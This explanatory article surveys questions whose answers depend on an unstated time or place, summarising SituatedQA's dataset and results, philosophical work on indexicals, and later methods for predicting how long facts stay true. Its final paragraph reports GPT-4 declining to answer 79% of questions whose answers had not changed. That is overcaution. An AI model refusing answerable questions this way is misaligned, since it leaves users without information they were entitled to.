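# Questions whose correct answer depends on an unstated time or place

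## What does a question leave out when it names no time or place?

"Who is the president?" is a context-dependent question, meaning that its correct answer depends on when or where it is asked. So are questions about the emergency number, the price of a stamp or the holder of a sports record. People answer such questions without trouble in conversation because both speakers share the same year and usually the same country. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer them for people all over the world, often long after their training text was written. To give a single answer, a model has to assume a time and a place, which it often leaves unstated.

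Two countries and two years already yield four correct answers:

| | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **France** | François Hollande | Emmanuel Macron |
| **United States** | Barack Obama | Donald Trump |

All four names answer the question "Who is the president?" The reply "Emmanuel Macron" is right in one cell and wrong in the other three. Adding either "of France" or "in 2026" to the question leaves two possible answers, and adding both leaves one. A year is sometimes not specific enough. Both countries changed presidents in 2017, the United States on 20 January and France on 14 May, so a question about that year needs an exact date.

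### A definition

The first systematic study of such questions turned the grid into a definition. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, start from a question *q* and a context. The context has a type, either temporal or geographical, and a value: a date or a year for the temporal type, a country, city or other political unit for the geographical one. Each value comes with the answer that is correct when someone asks *q* in that context. If *A*(*q*, *v*) stands for the correct answer to *q* at the value *v*, then *q* is context-dependent, for a given type, when

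there are two values *v*₁ and *v*₂ such that *A*(*q*, *v*₁) ≠ *A*(*q*, *v*₂).

The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" depends on the place: it is 1 October 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States. The answer to "How many seasons are there for American Horror Story?" depends on the time, since it was nine in September 2017 and ten two years later. The answer to "Who composed the music for the first Harry Potter film?" doesn't depend on either.

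The definition requires only that two differing values exist. One change is enough, so a question whose answer changed once, decades ago, counts as much as one whose answer changes every week. The wording of such a question may give no hint that its answer has changed. In Zhang and Choi's example, "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?", only someone who knows the country's history would know that the answer depends on the date, because the government moved the capital from Almaty in 1997.

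For simplicity, Zhang and Choi treat time and place separately, although "Who is the president?" needs both. They also exclude questions that presuppose something false in the context, such as a question about Google's chief executive before Google existed. This excludes "Who is the president?" when asked in Britain, which has a monarch, though a system that people use still has to reply to it.

### The time of asking and the time asked about

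The answer to "Who is the president?" depends on when someone asks, because the question is about the present. "Who was president in 1990?" specifies the year, so the answer is the same whether someone asks in 2016 or 2026. It still depends on the country: François Mitterrand for France, George H. W. Bush for the United States.

The tense of the verb doesn't reliably show whether a question's answer depends on when it is asked. "Who was president ten years ago?" is in the past tense, but the year it refers to depends on the year it is asked. In France, the correct answer was Jacques Chirac in 2016 and is François Hollande in 2026. Zhang and Choi give a less obvious example, "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?", for which the correct answer was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. This question is also in the past tense, but the asker wants the record as of the time of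 asking, so the answer can change.

Zhang and Choi fix such questions by adding a phrase such as "as of 2017" to the original wording. This states the original time of asking in the question itself, so the answer no longer depends on when someone reads it.

Place also divides in two: where the asker is and which place the asker has in mind. These are usually the same, and the definition assumes they are, because its geographical value is the location where someone asks. But a French tourist in New York who asks who will be president next year may well mean the president of France. Knowing where someone asks a question is therefore less help in interpreting it than knowing when they ask.

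### Missing context and ambiguous words

A question can also have more than one answer because a word or name in it has two senses. "What is the capital of Georgia?" can be answered with Tbilisi or Atlanta, because a country and an American state share the name. The hearer needs to know which Georgia the asker means. The asker's location may be a clue, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a person in Atlanta can ask about the country in the same words.

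The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, separated the two problems using the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice." Someone who knows English but nothing about the occasion can tell that some male person or animal either cannot shake off a bad habit or has part of his body caught in a tool. Grice held that to identify fully what the speaker said, one needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and which of the two meanings the speaker intended. The first two are facts about the occasion, but the choice between meanings would remain even if the hearer knew who was speaking, about whom and when.

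The two problems also differ in how many answers they can produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, an ambiguous word such as "bank" has a fixed and limited number of meanings, whereas a sentence such as "You are hungry" has one linguistic meaning but can convey a virtually unlimited number of things on different occasions. No list of answers to "Who is the president?" can be final, because every election in every republic may add to it, but one fact about the occasion rules out nearly all of them.

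Writers on language models do not always distinguish ambiguous questions from underspecified ones, which leave out information needed to determine which answer is correct. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) calls "What is the emergency phone number?" a locale-ambiguous question, although none of its words has two relevant senses. (A locale is a country or region together with its local facts, such as laws, units and phone numbers.) "Underspecified" is a clearer name for such a question. Besides time and place, a question can leave out other necessary details, such as the asker's age or the make of the machine they want to repair.

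### Why people leave the time and place out

Leaving out the time or place is normally good conversational practice, and Grice's theory explains why. He described talk as a cooperative activity in which each party expects the other's contributions to suit their shared purpose. They therefore expect, among other things, that a speaker will give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Grice compared this to mending a car. If one person needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, rather than two or six.

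A person in Lyon who asks a neighbour "Who is the president of France as of October 2026?" states a country and a date that the neighbour already knows, and the neighbour may wonder why. Grice was unsure whether the rule against saying too much should be a separate rule, since excess information might only waste time. But he also saw that it can mislead, because hearers look for a particular point in it. Mor-Lan and colleagues, who cite Grice, call the omission of "obvious" information the rule rather than the exception in human speech.

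Hearers fill in a missing time differently from a missing place. David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977) gave the standard account of indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on the context in which someone uses them. Kaplan distinguished two sorts of meaning, character and content. An expression's character is the rule that every competent speaker knows, such as that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Its content is what the rule yields on a given occasion. If one person says "I was insulted yesterday" today and another person says it tomorrow, the sentence has the same character both times but different contents. Character is a function from contexts to contents, much as the president question is a function from cells of the grid to names. On a traditional view that Kaplan discusses, the present tense contains a silent "now", so that "I am writing" means the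 same as "I am writing now". If that is right, "Who is the president?" has a slot for the time, and a rule of English fills it with the moment of asking.

No such rule supplies the country. Philosophers have argued over the same gap in "It's raining", which has no word for where the rain is falling. John Perry held that the place is still part of what the speaker asserts. He called it an "unarticulated constituent", a part of the message that corresponds to no part of the sentence. Kaplan was inclined to treat the sentence as neutral about place, with "here" as something a speaker can add. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* defends a neutral reading against Perry, on the ground that hearers look for a location because they care about who gets wet and which roads become slippery. *Unarticulated Constituents Revisited* takes up a case of François Recanati's that also challenges Perry's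 view. After weeks of drought, a single bell rings whenever any of the rain detectors spread over a territory goes off. A weatherman in the next room, who cannot see which detector it was, shouts "It's raining!" What he shouts makes perfect sense even though he has no particular place in mind.

The president question doesn't require us to decide which view is right, because on all of them a hearer who wants the place has to get it from outside the sentence, by working out what the speaker has in mind or what matters in the situation. In practice, annotators treated time and place differently in the older collections of questions from which Zhang and Choi drew. They wrote down the answer that was current when time mattered, but often rejected the question when place mattered, because they could not agree on which place to assume.

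### What a model has to go on

A person who hears a question face to face shares the asker's time and place, but a person at a distance may not. Kaplan noticed this effect in the answering machine message "I am not here now", where "now" has to mean the time when a caller hears the message rather than when the owner recorded it. Callers understand this well enough because they know what an answering machine is and can look at a clock.

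A language model learns from text written at many times and in many places. Someone in Paris wrote "the current president" in 2015, someone in Ohio wrote it in 2021, and both texts may be in the training data, with or without a date. When a user later asks a question, the model receives only the question and whatever text the operator's software adds. If the added text includes today's date or the user's country, the model can use them. If it doesn't, the model can't check the date or the user's location. The language of the question is then one of the few remaining clues to the place, but it is a weak one because people in many countries share English, French or Spanish.

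A model's training cutoff, the date of the newest text in its training data, adds a third date to the time of asking and the time asked about. Suppose a model's data end in December 2024 and a user asks in October 2026 who the president is. For the United States, the newest texts in the data describe Joe Biden as president and Donald Trump as his incoming successor. If the model answers as though it were still December 2024, it will wrongly name Biden. For France, the same mistake would still produce the right answer, because Macron held the office on both dates. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the model assumed the right year.

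A model's default context is the time or place it answers for when a question gives none, and the temporal part of that context is the assumed year. Either can arise without anyone choosing it, from the mixture of texts in the training data, from later training, or from both, so the type of model matters. A base model has been trained only to continue text. Given "Who is the president?", it may produce a name, but it may just as easily add more questions, as if completing a quiz. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, and it will normally treat the question as a request and reply to it. The chatbots that the public uses are instruction-tuned.

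Models also differ in where they get their facts. In closed-book answering, a model relies on what it stored in training, which Zhang and Choi describe as knowledge from a single snapshot of the web. In retrieval-based answering, the system first looks up relevant documents and then uses them to answer. Retrieval can bring in facts from after the training cutoff, but the system still has to settle on a country and a date, either when it searches or when it chooses among the results. The words "who is the president" match pages about dozens of current and former presidents, and even a fully up-to-date collection of documents contains nothing about where the user is.

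## What did SituatedQA, the first systematic study, measure and find?

In 2021, researchers usually tested question-answering systems on lists of questions with one accepted answer each. Each answer reflected the year and country in which it was written, but the system had to guess both. Zhang and Choi built the SituatedQA dataset to make this context explicit. Each entry pairs a question with a date or location and gives the answer that was correct then or there. Systems had two tasks, identifying the questions whose answers depend on context and answering them for a stated context. Zhang and Choi also tested how systems perform when their knowledge is older than the question.

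### Building the dataset

The questions came from four existing collections: Natural Questions (Google queries), MS MARCO (Bing queries), and two smaller sets, WebQuestions and TyDi QA. Zhang and Choi's *Datasheet for SITUATEDQA* describes three stages of work by crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk between October 2020 and March 2021. Workers first labelled whether a question's answer depended on time or place, then supplied answers for different contexts, and finally checked and revised those answers. They labelled about 9,000 questions for time dependence and 2,400 for place dependence.

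For a question that depends on time, the workers wrote a short timeline containing the current answer, the previous answer and the date each became correct. Zhang and Choi turned these timelines into two kinds of dated examples. "Start" examples use the date an answer became correct, and "sampled" examples use a random date while it was still correct. In their conference talk, they illustrate the difference with a question about the most recently appointed Supreme Court justice. The question is a start example when dated 26 October 2020, the day the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett. It is a sampled example when dated 25 March 2019, and the answer is then Brett Kavanaugh, who had joined the court the previous October.

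SituatedQA also attached dates to questions whose answers don't depend on time, such as "Where is Belize as of 2020?" These "static" examples test whether an irrelevant date makes a system answer incorrectly.

Place needed a different method because, as the previous section mentioned, annotators of the older collections had often rejected questions that depended on it. Zhang and Choi therefore made such questions by removing locations from existing ones. One program found the place name in a question, and a second, a parser, worked out its grammatical role. The role determined the edit:

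- If the place name modified a noun, as "US" does in "the US president", the program deleted it.
- If it followed a preposition, the program deleted the preposition too, so that "Who is the president of the US?" became "Who is the president?"
- If it was the subject, the program replaced it with "we" and adjusted the verb.

The program skipped questions that named more than one place and questions that shortening would have left with three words or fewer. Workers then judged whether the shortened question depended on place and, if it did, collected pairs of locations and answers. One such question was "How many gold medals did we win in the Winter Olympics 2018?" The answer is nine for the United States, 14 for Norway and none for Brazil.

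These edited questions are plausible, but nobody had typed them into a search engine in that form. Zhang and Choi list other limits of the dataset. It is entirely in English, every answer comes from Wikipedia, its timelines include only the two most recent answers, and it covers only a small fraction of the places where someone might ask a question.

### How common such questions are

Zhang and Choi report that roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions with short answers, depend on context. They give the figure in their abstract but don't show how they calculated it, so it is best to treat it as an estimate.

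Two other figures suggest that the order of magnitude is right. In their talk, Zhang and Choi cite an analysis of Natural Questions in which 20% of answers depended on when the question was asked. A 2020 study of ambiguous questions by Sewon Min and colleagues found that 13% of its examples were ambiguous because of time. Zhang and Choi consider the 13% too low, because some questions are also ambiguous for another reason, and people often don't regard a question as ambiguous if only one answer fits the present time and their own location.

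The dataset contains a much higher share of context-dependent questions, between 28% and 46% depending on the type and the part of the data. This is because of how Zhang and Choi chose the questions. They deliberately included extra questions from Natural Questions whose answers are in tables, which tend to hold facts that change, such as league records and season counts. They also removed a location from every place question before workers judged it, which made the question far more likely to depend on place than an ordinary query.

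It is harder to estimate how often people's questions depend on place than how often they depend on time. A count based on the older collections will be too low because annotators had already rejected many place questions. Such a count also describes search queries from before 2019, and people may ask chatbots different questions.

### Recognising a context-dependent question

For the first task, a program sees only the question and has to decide whether its answer depends on time or, in a separate test, on place. Zhang and Choi trained two sizes of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to make this decision, and compared them with people. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged questions that really are context-dependent) with recall (the share of context-dependent questions that get flagged). On the test questions, the results were:

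| | Time: accuracy | Time: F1 | Place: accuracy | Place: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random guessing** | 44.8 | 39.4 | 48.0 | 47.4 |
| **BERT, smaller** | 93.5 | 87.6 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| **BERT, larger** | 93.8 | 88.5 | 80.7 | 76.6 |
| **People** | 94.0 | 90.9 | 84.0 | 80.0 |

The larger model came within three or four points of people on every measure. The human scores are consistent with a sample of as few as 50 questions, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

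The people caught every question that depended on time but also flagged some that didn't, giving a precision of 83.3. The larger BERT was more precise, at 91.2, but missed about one in seven of the time-dependent questions. Both did worse on questions that depended on place.

A classifier can score well here without having the answer to the question. It can learn that questions about office-holders, such as "Who is the president?", usually depend on time. The Kazakhstan example from the previous section is harder, because most questions about capitals have had the same answer for a long time. The next section covers classifiers that later researchers built specifically for changing facts.

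### Answering for a stated time or place

In the second task, a system must answer a question for a given context. Zhang and Choi tested one system of each type described in the previous section. The retrieval-based system was DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval), which finds Wikipedia passages and extracts an answer from them. The closed-book system was the language model BART-large. Both are very small by 2026 standards, and both were trained on NQ-Open questions. On the ordinary NQ-Open test, DPR scored 41.5% and BART-large scored 24.1%.

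Zhang and Choi tested each system in three ways. First, they gave it the question alone, so it gave the same answer whatever the intended context. Second, they added the context in words, such as "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo". Third, they also fine-tuned the system (trained it further) on SituatedQA questions with their contexts added. The scores are exact-match percentages, which count an answer only if its text matches the reference answer after minor tidying.

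| | Time | Place |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval-based, question alone** | 19.4 | 6.1 |
| **Retrieval-based, context added** | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| **Retrieval-based, context added and fine-tuned** | 23.0 | 26.5 |
| **Closed-book, question alone** | 16.2 | 7.1 |
| **Closed-book, context added** | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| **Closed-book, context added and fine-tuned** | 18.3 | 16.8 |
| **People** | 57.0 | 34.0 |

Naming the place quadrupled the accuracy of the retrieval-based system and doubled that of the closed-book one. Some gain was inevitable, since a system that gives one answer to the medal question can't be right for Norway, Brazil and the United States at once.

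Naming the date appeared to make no difference, or even to do slight harm. But the time column is an average over the static, sampled and start examples, which behaved differently. For the retrieval-based system, the scores were:

| | Static (400) | Sampled (1,472) | Start (923) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question alone** | 44.2 | 16.0 | 14.2 |
| **Date added** | 28.8 | 15.9 | 18.5 |
| **Date added and fine-tuned** | 39.8 | 17.2 | 24.9 |

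Most of the drop in accuracy came from static questions, whose answers don't depend on the date. Adding a phrase such as "as of 2020" lowered the system's accuracy on them by 15 points. On the other questions, its average rose slightly with the date added, from about 15.3 to 16.9, and reached about 20.2 after fine-tuning. The closed-book system also lost accuracy on static questions, from 27.2 to 19.5, but its average on the rest fell slightly too, from about 14.4 to 13.7.

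The retrieval-based system improved only on start examples, probably because adding a date to the question helps it find pages that mention that date. Many pages about Barrett mention 26 October 2020, but few pages about the Supreme Court mention 25 March 2019. To answer for the 2019 date, a system has to find the appointments before and after it and work out who was the newest justice in between. Real users mostly ask on dates like this one, for which even the fine-tuned system reached only 17.2%.

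The systems also did worse on rare places, which Zhang and Choi defined as those appearing fewer than five times in the dataset. With the location named, the closed-book system scored 19.2% for common places and 9.2% for rare ones. The retrieval-based system, which could look up facts instead of relying on those it had stored, scored 27.5% and 22.1%, and fine-tuning narrowed its gap to about three points.

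Zhang and Choi produced the human scores by answering 100 random examples of each type themselves. Their 34% for place looks surprisingly low, largely because of how answers were scored. The scoring treats "July 5, 1945" and "5 July 1945" as different answers because the text differs, and over half of the place examples have an answer that involves a time expression. Other mismatches came from questions that were ambiguous in some further way. The 34% is therefore not a ceiling on what a system could achieve, and the fine-tuned system's 26.5% doesn't show that it was nearly as good as a person. With only 100 examples, the human score for place also has a margin of error of about nine points either way, wide enough to include 26.5%.

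### Right answers to the wrong question

An answer, such as the name of last year's champion, can be wrong for the stated context but right for another. To count these cases, Zhang and Choi scored every reply twice, first against the answer for the intended context and then against the answers for all the contexts that workers collected for that question.

When the closed-book system received a location-dependent question that didn't name the location, 7.1% of its answers were right for the intended location, but 25.1% were right for at least one location in the dataset. Most of the answers that were right for some location were therefore wrong for the intended one, as one would expect if the system had to guess.

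Naming the place in the question reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The closed-book system's answers were right for the named place 14.5% of the time and right for some place 22.6% of the time, so more than a third of the answers that were right for some place were wrong for the one named. For the retrieval-based system, the share was about a fifth. The same pattern appeared with dates, even after fine-tuning. The retrieval-based system's answers were right for the stated date 23.0% of the time and right for some date 29.7% of the time. The true rate of such errors is probably higher, because the dataset records only two answers per timeline and a few places per question.

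A related test measured whether the systems could give the previous answer to a question when the word "previously" was put in front of it. The retrieval-based system gave the current answer 19.5% of the time but the previous one only 6.4% of the time, barely more than the 6.2% without the added word. Fine-tuning raised its score for previous answers to 11.3%. The closed-book system's score for previous answers rose from 4.0% to 4.8% with the word added and to 8.0% with fine-tuning. Both systems were much worse at giving previous answers than current ones, even though at least some text about the previous answers should have been available to them, since those answers had once been current.

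### What happened when the facts had changed

Zhang and Choi explained in their talk that the parts of a question-answering system in this period tended to come from around the same time. The NQ-Open questions and answers dated from 2018, the copy of Wikipedia that DPR normally searched was from December 2018, and the closed-book model's training text ended in February 2019. A system could score well by giving answers that were correct in 2018, because the test's answers were from 2018 too. SituatedQA's current answers dated from February 2021, so they were newer than the text the systems relied on.

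Zhang and Choi divided the questions by whether the answer had changed since 2018. They then gave the retrieval-based system a copy of Wikipedia from February 2021 and asked both systems for the current answer, without including a date in the question.

| | Text from | Unchanged answers (267) | Changed answers (209) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-book** | Feb 2019 | 28.8 | 5.3 |
| **Closed-book, fine-tuned** | Feb 2019 | 28.1 | 6.7 |
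| **Retrieval-based, old Wikipedia** | Dec 2018 | 27.3 | 7.2 |
| **Retrieval-based, new Wikipedia** | Feb 2021 | 26.6 | 11.5 |
| **Retrieval-based, new Wikipedia, fine-tuned** | Feb 2021 | 28.1 | 17.2 |

Switching to the new version of Wikipedia raised accuracy on changed answers from 7.2% to 11.5%, or from 15 correct answers to 24. Accuracy on unchanged answers hardly moved and was still 15 points higher, which is the "roughly 15 point drop" in the study's abstract. Fine-tuning on the newly collected answers then raised accuracy on changed answers to 17.2%, or 36 correct answers.

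Current documents alone were therefore not enough. Zhang and Choi didn't isolate the reason, but two are plausible. DPR had been trained on questions paired with answers from 2018, and it learned from them which passages to pick and which words to extract. A new copy of Wikipedia also still contains a lot of old information. For example, an article about past Olympics held in Sochi still closely matches a question about where the last Winter Games took place.

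Age does not explain all of the 15-point gap. The two groups contain different questions, and facts that change every year or two may be harder to answer at any time. The closed-book system also got 11 of the changed answers right, although its training text ended two years before the test. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, and some of the changes may have happened before February 2019, so a correct answer on a changed fact is not always a sign of newer knowledge. The improvements are also only a few answers out of 209, with nine more correct from the new documents and 12 more from fine-tuning.

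### Did the models assume the United States or India?

The study's best-known claim about place is that models are strongly biased towards assuming that the asker is in the United States or India. Zhang and Choi had expected models to favour the few places that people ask about most. Their evidence comes from the runs in which the systems received the question without its location. If a system answers correctly for some location, they reasoned, it must have assumed that location. They then compared the share of correct answers between places:

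| | Examples | Retrieval-based: correct | Closed-book: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 42 | 23.8% (10) | 23.8% (10) |
| **India** | 20 | 10.0% (2) | 10.0% (2) |
| **Other common places** | 203 | 5.9% (12) | 6.4% (13) |
| **Rare places** | 240 | 2.9% (7) | 4.6% (11) |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages, and they show how little evidence supports the claim. Each system answered only two questions correctly for India. With one fewer, India would have scored 5%, below the average for the other common places. The American result is firmer. Allowing for chance, ten out of 42 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 13% to 39%, and the retrieval-based system's 12 out of 203 with one of 3% to 10%, so the ranges don't overlap. In their talk, Zhang and Choi named only the United States.

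A larger sample would not have solved the other problem, which is that the method counts only correct answers. To answer correctly for a place, a system has to assume that place and also get the fact right. Leaving aside answers that happen to be the same in two countries,

share correct for a place = share of questions where the system assumes that place × share of those it answers correctly.

A system that always assumed the United States and answered a quarter of the American questions correctly would score 25%. So would a system that assumed the United States half the time and got half of those questions right. The score therefore doesn't separate how often a system assumes the United States from how accurately it answers when it does. Wrong answers also provide no evidence of the assumed place under this method, even when an answer is clearly about India and only the number is wrong.

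Zhang and Choi's results for questions that name the place offer a rough check on whether the systems default to common places, because naming the place removes the need to guess it. Leaving the place out cut the closed-book system's accuracy by about half for both common places (from 19.2% to 9.4%) and rare ones (from 9.2% to 4.6%), so its better results for common places could come entirely from knowing more about them. The retrieval-based system kept a third of its accuracy for common places (from 27.5% to 9.1%) but only about an eighth for rare ones (from 22.1% to 2.9%), so it does seem to default to common places. The published figures don't allow the same comparison for the United States alone.

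About a quarter of the closed-book system's answers to questions without a place were right for at least one location in the dataset. Sorting those answers by the location they fitted would have shown more directly which place the system assumed by default. An American default is a reasonable reading of the 2021 results, but its strength is unknown. Stronger evidence comes from later studies designed to measure which country models assume.

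### Later uses of the dataset

Recent studies that use SituatedQA have measured other things, so their results can't be compared directly with the exact-match scores from 2021. The closest comparison is *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), in which Kim, Shim and colleagues tested only the search step, using the test questions dated 2018 to 2021 and documents from different years. They scored the search results with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top.

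Stating the year in the question still helped very little with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a search model with eight billion parameters, about 70 times as many as DPR. Its score rose from 28.1 to 30.5 on questions about 2018 and from 33.9 to 35.2 on questions about 2021. Kim and colleagues also trained small search models to prefer documents from a chosen year. The one trained towards 2018 scored 43.9 on questions that named 2018 but only 18.3 on questions that named 2021, so the year used in training had more effect than the year in the question.

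In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 language models, including GPT-4o and o1, avoid giving a single definite answer when a question lacks the information to settle one. They included SituatedQA's place questions but left out its time questions, reasoning that these usually have more than one answer rather than none. The same could be said of "Who is the president?" without a country, so the distinction is debatable. They measured only whether a model commits to an answer, so it gets no credit for choosing the right country.

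*MRAG* (2024) introduced 1,000 test questions adapted from SituatedQA and a similar dataset, TimeQA. Annotators changed the dates and the wording of the time references but kept the answers the same. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark about outdated documents, groups SituatedQA with datasets whose questions state their time explicitly, rather than those that ask about the present. That is accurate for the main answering task, where each question came with "as of" and a date. Most of SituatedQA's scores therefore measure how well a system uses a context it is given. Only the runs with the question alone and the test on changed facts are relevant to what it does without one.

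The dataset's "current" answers date from early 2021, and Zhang and Choi expected that later changes would require new ones. A chatbot that correctly names today's record-holder would be marked wrong against a five-year-old reference answer, unless the question includes the original date. Exact-match scoring would also penalise it for replying in a full sentence.

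## How can a system recognise that an answer depends on time or place?

A system that recognises a context-dependent question can look up the current answer, say which year and country it assumed, or ask the user. Researchers have developed two main methods for recognising that an answer depends on time: predicting how long a fact will stay true, and sorting questions by whether their answers change. They have paid much less attention to place.

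### Why recognition is hard

Recognising that an answer can change often takes knowledge that isn't in the question. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, point out that for questions about a person, it matters whether that person is alive. The answer to "How many works has Stephen King written?" changes whenever he publishes a book. A program needs the information that Charles Dickens is dead to recognise that the same question about him doesn't change in this way.

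Other questions have two readings, only one of which depends on place. "When were electric trains introduced?" may be about the first electric trains anywhere or the first in the asker's country. Both readings are valid, and the annotators who labelled questions for Zhang and Choi disagreed about this one. Overall agreement was only moderate to good, at 0.62 for time and 0.56 for place on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and Choi discarded 11% of the questions because the votes were split or most annotators chose "maybe", so the data for their classifiers left out some of the hardest cases.

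### Why estimates of how common they are differ

The 13% figure for time in the previous section comes from *AmbigQA*, by Min, Michael and colleagues (2020). They asked workers to find every plausible answer to 14,042 Google queries, then sorted 100 of the queries by type of ambiguity. Some queries, such as "When does the new family guy season come out?", have a list of answers that keeps growing, so the workers covered at most the three latest events before 2018.

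More recent counts come from studies with other aims. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 questions from the same dataset and removed those whose answers change over time. Pletenev and colleagues looked for changing answers in six popular question collections. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) compared the first and last versions of queries that three junior researchers reworded after seeing an answer. The queries came from real logs of their two weeks working with DR Tulu, an AI research assistant.

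| | Questions | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Min and colleagues** | 100 Google queries | 13% | Ambiguous because of time |
| **Zhang and Choi** | Google queries (NQ-Open) | 16.5% | Answer depends on time or place |
| **Lee and colleagues** | 2,000 Google queries | 16% | Answer changes over time |
| **Pletenev and colleagues** | Google queries (Natural Questions) | 18% | Answer changes over time |
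| **Pletenev and colleagues** | Six collections, average | 10% | Answer changes over time |
| ***How Specific Do I Need to Be?*** | 176 reworded AI queries | 45% | First version lacked a time, place, population or domain |

The first four figures all describe questions from the same collection of Google queries, so they don't independently confirm each other. The 13% may also have a different denominator. Min and colleagues' categories add up to 121%, because a question can belong to several. None is for unambiguous questions, so the 100 queries were probably all ambiguous. About half of the dataset's questions are ambiguous, so the share among all questions would be nearer 7%. Lee and colleagues' 16% isn't a natural rate either, because they balanced their sample across types of question. They also kept 28 time-dependent questions whose answers they expected to last, such as which country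 has the most people.

The 45% is higher mainly because it covers only queries that the researchers had found reason to reword, and it combines four kinds of missing information. It is weak evidence of how often people leave out the time or place in ordinary chats. Chat questions may differ from searches. Most of the questions that Pletenev and colleagues first gathered from tests of an AI chat assistant had changing answers, though they don't give the exact share.

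None of these counts isolates questions that leave out a place. Zhang and Choi estimated that about 5% of questions in the older collections name a location, but a system doesn't need to assume a default location for those.

### The chance that an old answer still holds

Suppose a model learned two years ago who runs a certain company, and that such facts change every four years on average. If a change is equally likely in every month, however long the current answer has already lasted, then

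P(still correct after *t* years) = e^(−*t*/*τ*),

where *τ* is the average time between changes. Here *t* = 2 and *τ* = 4, so the chance is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The calculation also assumes that the answer was right when the model learned it and that an old answer never becomes correct again.

The assumption of a constant rate is reasonable for unscheduled changes such as resignations, but not for fixed terms. If an office changes hands exactly every four years, and the model could have learned the holder's name at any point in the term, the chance after *t* years is 1 − *t*/4 until it reaches zero:

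| Years since the model learned the answer | Constant rate | Fixed four-year term |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 78% | 75% |
| **2** | 61% | 50% |
| **4** | 37% | 0% |

Knowing when an officeholder's term began removes most of the uncertainty about whether a name is still correct. A name learned in the first month of a term will normally still be right two years later, while one learned in the third year will be wrong by then.

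For some questions, how often the answer changes depends on the situation. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, give the example "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?", whose answer can change within hours during the Games but stays the same between them. They classed 1,121 of the 4,031 questions in their dataset as having a variable rate of change. A language model supplied the labels, choosing among 12 classes from "within an hour" to "never", and human annotators agreed with 76% of those they checked. The best of the six models tested, Gemma 3 27B, picked the labelled class for 52% of questions and came within one class for 79%. When a question's class differed between two described situations, the model got both right only 15% of the time.

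An average can also hide large differences between facts. If every fact in a group changes every four years on average, a randomly chosen answer has a 61% chance of still being correct after two years. If half the facts change every year on average and the other half every seven years, the group's average is still four years, but the chance falls to 44%. A system therefore needs to estimate how often each fact changes.

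### Predicting how long a fact lasts

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a model to estimate how long a fact will stay true. The model receives the fact as a statement. For "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", the correct output is four years. One version predicts a single number, and the other assigns a probability to each of 13 duration classes, from seconds to centuries. Zhang and Choi chose these classes because they were common in their data.

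One model, a version of BERT, predicts how long a fact lasts. Its input is a statement followed by the word "lasting" and two blanks, one for a number and one for a unit. The training examples didn't have to be labelled by hand. One set came from Wikidata, a public database of facts with dates, where the duration is the time from the start of one answer to the start of the next. The other came from news sentences that mention a duration, such as a report of a goalkeeper's 12-month contract. Training on Wikidata worked much better than training on news alone. The model's predictions were within three years of the true duration for 65% of time-dependent facts from Google queries, compared with 11% for always guessing the average.

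The prediction then lowers the confidence of a separate question-answering system. If *m* is the time since that system's training data ended and *d* is the fact's duration, the adjustment is

new confidence = old confidence × P(*d* > *m*).

In Zhang and Choi's example, a system trained in 2018 answers questions in 2021. It is 90% confident that the Burj Khalifa is the world's tallest building, and the chance that this has changed is only 5%, so its confidence falls to about 85%. It is also 80% confident that Pink sang the American anthem at the Super Bowl. That fact has a 90% chance of having changed, so its confidence falls to 8%. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies by the chance that the fact has changed, which would have the opposite effect, but these numbers fit the version above.)

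Zhang and Choi tested the method on 322 SituatedQA questions, 157 of which had new answers by 2021. They used the closed-book system T5 and the retrieval-based system DPR, which searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Both answered over a third of the questions correctly when scored against the 2018 answers, but only about 17% when scored against the 2021 answers, and their confidence had not fallen to match. The measure below, expected calibration error, sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so lower is better.

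| | No adjustment | Same cut for every answer | Cut based on each fact | Changed answers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T5** | 0.265 | 0.180 | 0.131 | 0.116 |
| **DPR** | 0.433 | 0.259 | 0.235 | 0.172 |

The full method reduced the error by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, while the paper's introduction claims 50–60%. Much of the gain came from lower confidence overall, since cutting every answer's confidence by the same amount achieved 63% of the improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR. The full method hardly helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, T5 stayed at about 0.77 and DPR rose from 0.63 to 0.65.

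The predictions were more useful for deciding when to look something up. A combined system used T5's answer when the predicted chance that the fact had changed was below 50%, and otherwise used DPR with a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. It got 20.5% of the questions right and searched for fewer than half of them. Searching every time gave 19.6%, only about three fewer correct answers, so the main benefit was fewer searches. Zhang and Choi also put the same questions to GPT-4, which declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

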